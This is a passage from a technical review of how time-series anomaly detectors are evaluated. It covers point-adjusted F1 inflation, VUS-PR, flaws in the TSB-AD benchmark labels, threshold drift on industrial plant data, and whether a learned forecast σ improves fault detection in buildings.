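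Point adjustment also raises the scores of detectors that have no skill. Suppose a series has 10,000 readings and one fault that lasts for 500 of them, and a program flags 1% of readings at random. It will flag about five readings inside the fault and 95 outside. Precision is 5%, recall is 1% and F1 is 0.017. The chance of at least one flag inside the fault is 99%, so after point adjustment all 500 faulty readings usually count as detected. Precision then rises to 500/595, or 84%, recall to 100% and F1 to 0.91.

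This also happens on real benchmarks. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that Kim and colleagues compared random scores with leading detectors in 2022. On most data sets, the random scores had the highest point-adjusted F1 and the lowest plain F1. Point-adjusted results in older papers are therefore almost no evidence that a detector works.

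One repair, PA%K, adjusts an anomalous stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) reports the area under the curve of F1 against K, which avoids choosing a single K. When one warning per anomaly is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which combines the precision of individual flags with the share of anomalous stretches that contain a flag. The random program scores only 0.095 on it, because 95% of its flags are false. *Navigating the Metric Maze* also describes a version of point adjustment that counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm comes within the anomaly's first k readings, which suits faults that need a quick response.

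In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random scores can still score well on the newer measures, using six benchmarks. A single random run reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of series, whichever measure was used. Reporting the best of several random runs raised that share for some measures. With affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags that are close in time to an anomaly, the share rose to a quarter after three runs and 98% after 41. With measures based on the ROC curve, it reached a quarter after about ten runs. With measures based on precision and recall, it hardly rose, except on one benchmark. A builder who tries ten settings and reports only the best one makes a milder version of the same mistake.

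VUS-PR, which many recent papers use, also allows for imprecise labels. It extends the edges of each labelled anomaly by a buffer, computes the area under the precision–recall curve, and averages this area over many buffer lengths. *PaAno* (2026) uses it as one of six measures, on the grounds that a reliable evaluation needs several. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that computing it for 32 detectors on 870 series took more than seven and a half hours, and criticizes it for applying the same buffers to a short spike and a long fault. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* examines 37 measures. For one building, it is simpler to report the number of false alarms a year, the share of faults caught and the delay before the first alarm.

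### Flawed labels and the TSB-AD benchmark

*LEAP* (2026) points out that older benchmarks contain wrong labels, anomalies that any method would find, and series that end in a failure. If every series ends in a failure, a rule that flags the final readings scores well without using their values.

Liu and Paparrizos responded in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) with TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 inspected series from 40 data sets. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes each series as a training stretch followed by a labelled test stretch. The benchmark's official lists contain 68 series for tuning and 530 others for evaluation, according to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). TSB-AD reports nine measures, including point-adjusted F1, but uses VUS-PR as the main one.

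TSB-AD's training stretches should be normal, but Lan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Anlu*, found labelled anomalies in 35 of the 350 that belong to the single-variable evaluation series. A σ learned from those 35 stretches would be too large. Anomalies are also much more common in TSB-AD than in most buildings. *PaAno+* (2026) reports that they make up 4.5% of readings in the single-variable series and 5.0% in the others. A three-sigma rule for 4σ faults has a precision of 94% when 4.5% of readings are anomalous, but only 24% when one hour in 1,000 is anomalous.

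Detectors still score well below the maximum VUS-PR of 1 on the benchmark. On the 180 multivariate evaluation series, *LEAP* lists a VUS-PR of 0.41 for the best neural forecasting detector. The best detector that compares learned representations with a stored bank reaches 0.48.

A company's own fault records may be less reliable than the labels in a public benchmark. In the solar heating data, Ebmeier and colleagues considered the labels from the built-in fault detection unreliable, and two of the manufacturer's engineers changed 2,170 days from fault-free to faulty, about half of all faulty days in the final test set. The new labels alone raised the best F1 of a simple forecasting network from 0.44 to 0.75. The engineers judged the raw readings, but the team used early versions of its own model and one rival model to choose which days to show them, so the new labels may favour those two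 models.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Area-under-the-curve metrics measure how well a score ranks anomalies above normal readings. An alarm also needs a threshold, which has to be set from normal data. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied ranking and threshold setting separately, using recordings of cyberattacks on three industrial test plants.

Their score extends the z-score to many sensors. For a vector r of residuals, it is

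e = ½(r − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(r − μ₀),

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the residuals on normal training data. For one series this is z²/2, with a constant σ. They compared it with the scoring rule of GDN, an existing neural forecaster, using the same GDN residuals for both. The test had 40,171 time steps from HAI, one of the plants.

| | Covariance score | GDN's rule |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.890 | 0.842 |
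| Average precision | 0.573 | 0.377 |
| Recall at an actual false alarm rate of 1% | 67% | 43% |
| False alarm rate with a threshold set for 0.5% | 2.19% | 0.51% |
| Recall with that threshold | 72% | 38% |

The covariance score ranks attacks much better, but its threshold gives more than four times the intended false alarms. One likely reason is that dividing by small variances magnifies small changes in normal behaviour. The covariance score is still better because it finds more attacks at an equal false alarm rate, but it needs a threshold set on more representative normal data.

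The mismatch was far worse at SWaT, a water treatment plant. With thresholds set to flag 1% of normal training readings, four of five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal test readings. Three of these four ranked attack readings above normal ones fairly well, with ROC areas between 0.81 and 0.85. For one of them, replacing the threshold with the 99th percentile of recent scores cut the false alarm rate from 80% to 3.3% and still caught 71% of attack readings. With the same change, GDN had a 10% false alarm rate and caught 16% of attack readings, so μ₀ and Σ₀ needed updating too.

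Constantly updating everything is no better, because a long attack then becomes part of "normal". Shi and colleagues propose a check that needs no labels. For one series, it amounts to taking the median z² of each hour and then the median of those values. They keep the old mean and covariance if the result is below 3 and consider an update if it is above 10. Across 15 combinations of detector and plant, the average ROC area was 0.751 if they never updated, 0.759 if they always did and 0.809 if they followed the check. The check uses the whole recording, so it can't yet run live. On short batches from a chemical plant, only five of the 17 updates it suggested helped.

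Better forecasts didn't guarantee better detection either. Extra training cut GDN's squared error on normal HAI data by 27%. Average precision then fell from 0.573 to 0.452 with μ₀ and Σ₀ recomputed from the new residuals, but rose to 0.593 with the old values. Anyone who improves the forecaster therefore has to repeat the whole test.

### What a learned σ adds

The solar heating study, which Ebmeier and colleagues revised in 2026, gives the clearest evidence on a learned σ, although its model does not forecast. The model compresses a day of minute-by-minute data from eight signals, such as the collector temperature and the pump control, into a short code. It then reconstructs the day from the code, with a μ and a σ for each minute and signal. It trains only on data from healthy systems, using β-NLL with β = 0.5, so it should reconstruct faulty days badly. The anomaly score is the average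 Gaussian NLL over the day.

The model receives a day's data as input before classifying that day, so it can easily reproduce some faults. For example, a shutdown caused by a fault looks like an ordinary dormant day. The model also gives only one result per day, which suits a service team reviewing old data but not an hourly alarm.

To measure how well a threshold carries over to a new system, they held out each test system in turn, applied the threshold with the best F1 on the other systems to it, and averaged the F1 over the held-out systems.

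| Method | F1 on a new system | Best F1 on all days pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Network with learned σ | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Linear reconstruction (PCA), constant σ per minute and signal | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Similar network without learned σ | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Best forecasting network (CNN) | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much simpler method that took less than half an hour to tune. The learned σ barely beats PCA when one threshold is fitted to all days, but clearly beats it on new systems.

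A learned σ could help by improving the training of μ or by improving the score. Training networks with two losses and scoring each network in two ways separated these effects. With β = 1, the network still learns σ, but μ gets the same gradients as under squared error.

| Training | Score | F1 on a new system | Best F1 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | NLL | 0.455 | 0.773 |
| β = 0.5 | Squared error | 0.330 | 0.741 |
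| β = 1 | NLL | 0.429 | 0.726 |
| β = 1 | Squared error | 0.342 | 0.726 |

Using σ in the score raised F1 on new systems by 0.125 with one loss and 0.087 with the other. Under the NLL score, changing the training loss changed F1 by only 0.026, about as much as the spread between the ten runs for each combination. Most of the gain therefore comes from putting residuals from different systems and times on one scale, as a z-score does.

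Both F1 figures come from thresholds set using labelled test days. In a stricter test, each threshold was a percentile of the scores on healthy validation systems, much as a builder would choose n. At the 99th percentile, the learned σ had an F1 of 0.46 on new systems and PCA had 0.33. At the 95th percentile, the figures were 0.50 and 0.42, but PCA was better on all days pooled, at 0.75 against 0.66.

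On the healthy validation systems, the spread-skill ratio (the typical predicted σ divided by the typical error) was 0.98, close to the ideal of 1. However, most intervals contained too many readings, and a few very large residuals offset this in the ratio. Errors with fat tails produce the same pattern, so a three-sigma rule on single readings would probably raise more false alarms than expected for Gaussian errors.

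Ebmeier and colleagues also warn that the score gives less weight to deviations where the predicted σ is large, so it could miss faults there. They found no such case, but nobody re-examined all the days. The days that the engineers did check were chosen partly using early versions of the model, which made such a case harder to find.

The study looked for anomalies using the daily average of a score that includes both z² and ln σ, so it did not test the n-sigma rule itself. Comparing this score with z² alone would show whether the ln σ term helps or hurts.

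### Detectors that use forecasts

Karami and colleagues tested forecasts on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, 58 series that include server loads, road traffic and advertising data. They trained four forecasters on the first 70% of each series, used the next 15% for validation and tested on the final 15%. For the three-sigma rule, they computed one σ per series from the training residuals, so the comparison gives no evidence about a learned σ.

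As noted earlier, the three-sigma rule had the best F1 on the residuals of their recurrent network, at 0.688. A rule based on the interquartile range had the lowest, at 0.621. There are several reasons to doubt these figures:

- The reported false positive rate of the three-sigma rule is 21.5%, about 80 times the Gaussian 0.27%.
- On a constant series without anomalies, two classical methods forecast perfectly and still have an F1 of about 0.5. With no anomalies to find, F1 can't be above zero.
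- The published procedure removes the seasonal pattern before splitting the series, so test readings influence the training data.
- The procedure applies the three-sigma rule to absolute residuals, while the text defines it for signed ones. For Gaussian errors, the rule on absolute residuals acts like n = 2.6 and flags 0.9% of normal readings.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the three-sigma rule or against it.

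#### Foundation models without retraining

Uray and colleagues' test of an early TimesFM at the SWaT plant, described earlier, found that errors peak at the edges of an anomaly and vanish inside it. They summed the raw errors of 51 channels without dividing by any σ, and chose the threshold that maximized F1 on the test data. They report an F1 close to zero, which can't be the maximum because flagging every reading would score about 0.22. A second approach fed the model's internal representations to a standard outlier detector and reached 0.480, while a PCA method scored 0.833. They suggest using such models to detect changes instead. For a building manager who needs one alarm when a fault begins, a peak at the edge may be enough, and a score that counts every faulty reading underrates a detector that provides it.

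In *Reverso*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a small forecaster, without retraining it, on the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive. They ranked the segments of each series by mean absolute error and counted the series as detected if the segment with the labelled anomaly was among those with the highest error.

| Share of segments flagged | Reverso | Timer, an earlier pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
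| 1% | 88 (35%) | 51 (20%) |
| 3% | 126 (50%) | 110 (44%) |
| 10% | 188 (75%) | 172 (69%) |

These results are well above chance, but the flagging rates are high for an alarm. Flagging 1% of readings corresponds to n = 2.6 for Gaussian errors, and in an hourly series it means about 88 flagged hours a year. The test also ranks segments within a finished series, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would work.

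Zhou, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) find in *Normality Constraint Learning* that pretrained models often forecast anomalies about as accurately as normal data, which points to the same weakness in raw forecast errors. They leave the model unchanged and add a small module, trained on a few normal stretches, that pulls the model's forecasts towards normal patterns.

Lan and colleagues compared detectors on series whose training stretches contain no labelled anomalies. On 137 series from Yahoo, where many anomalies are single spikes, TimesFM had a VUS-PR of 0.90 and Chronos 0.86. On 228 series from the UCR archive, where anomalies tend to be unusual shapes, they scored 0.06 and 0.07. Their own detector scored 0.93 on Yahoo and 0.56 on UCR. It outputs an anomaly score instead of a forecast and takes a record of normal operation as an extra input. On the 350 single-variable evaluation series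 of TSB-AD, adding this record raised the average VUS-PR from 0.542 to 0.607. Replacing the record's values with zeros lowered the average to 0.499, so the detector uses the record.

#### Which tests used a learned σ

| Test | Output | σ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebmeier and colleagues | reconstruction | learned | threshold on the daily NLL |
| Karami and colleagues | forecast | constant | three-sigma rule and three others |
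| Shi and colleagues | forecast (GDN) | constant covariance | percentile of normal scores |
| Uray and colleagues | forecast | none | best threshold on the test data |
| Fu and colleagues | forecast | none | ranking of raw errors |

None of these studies applied an n-sigma rule with a learned σ to forecasts. Eiteneuer and Niggemann did so on the Dutch power series, but they set the limit at 8σ and did not compare the learned σ with a constant one.

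A builder can make that comparison on one building by attaching three versions of σ to the same point forecasts: one pooled value, one value per hour and the learned σ. For each version, the builder chooses n so that the rule raises the same number of alarms on held-out normal weeks, then counts how many labelled faults it catches. If there are too few labelled faults, the builder can add 20, 40 or 80 kW to randomly chosen normal readings and count how many of those the rule catches instead. With 500 artificial faults of one size, a detection rate near 84% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 90%. Artificial faults cover only the kinds of fault the builder thought of, so the builder should still count any real ones on record separately.
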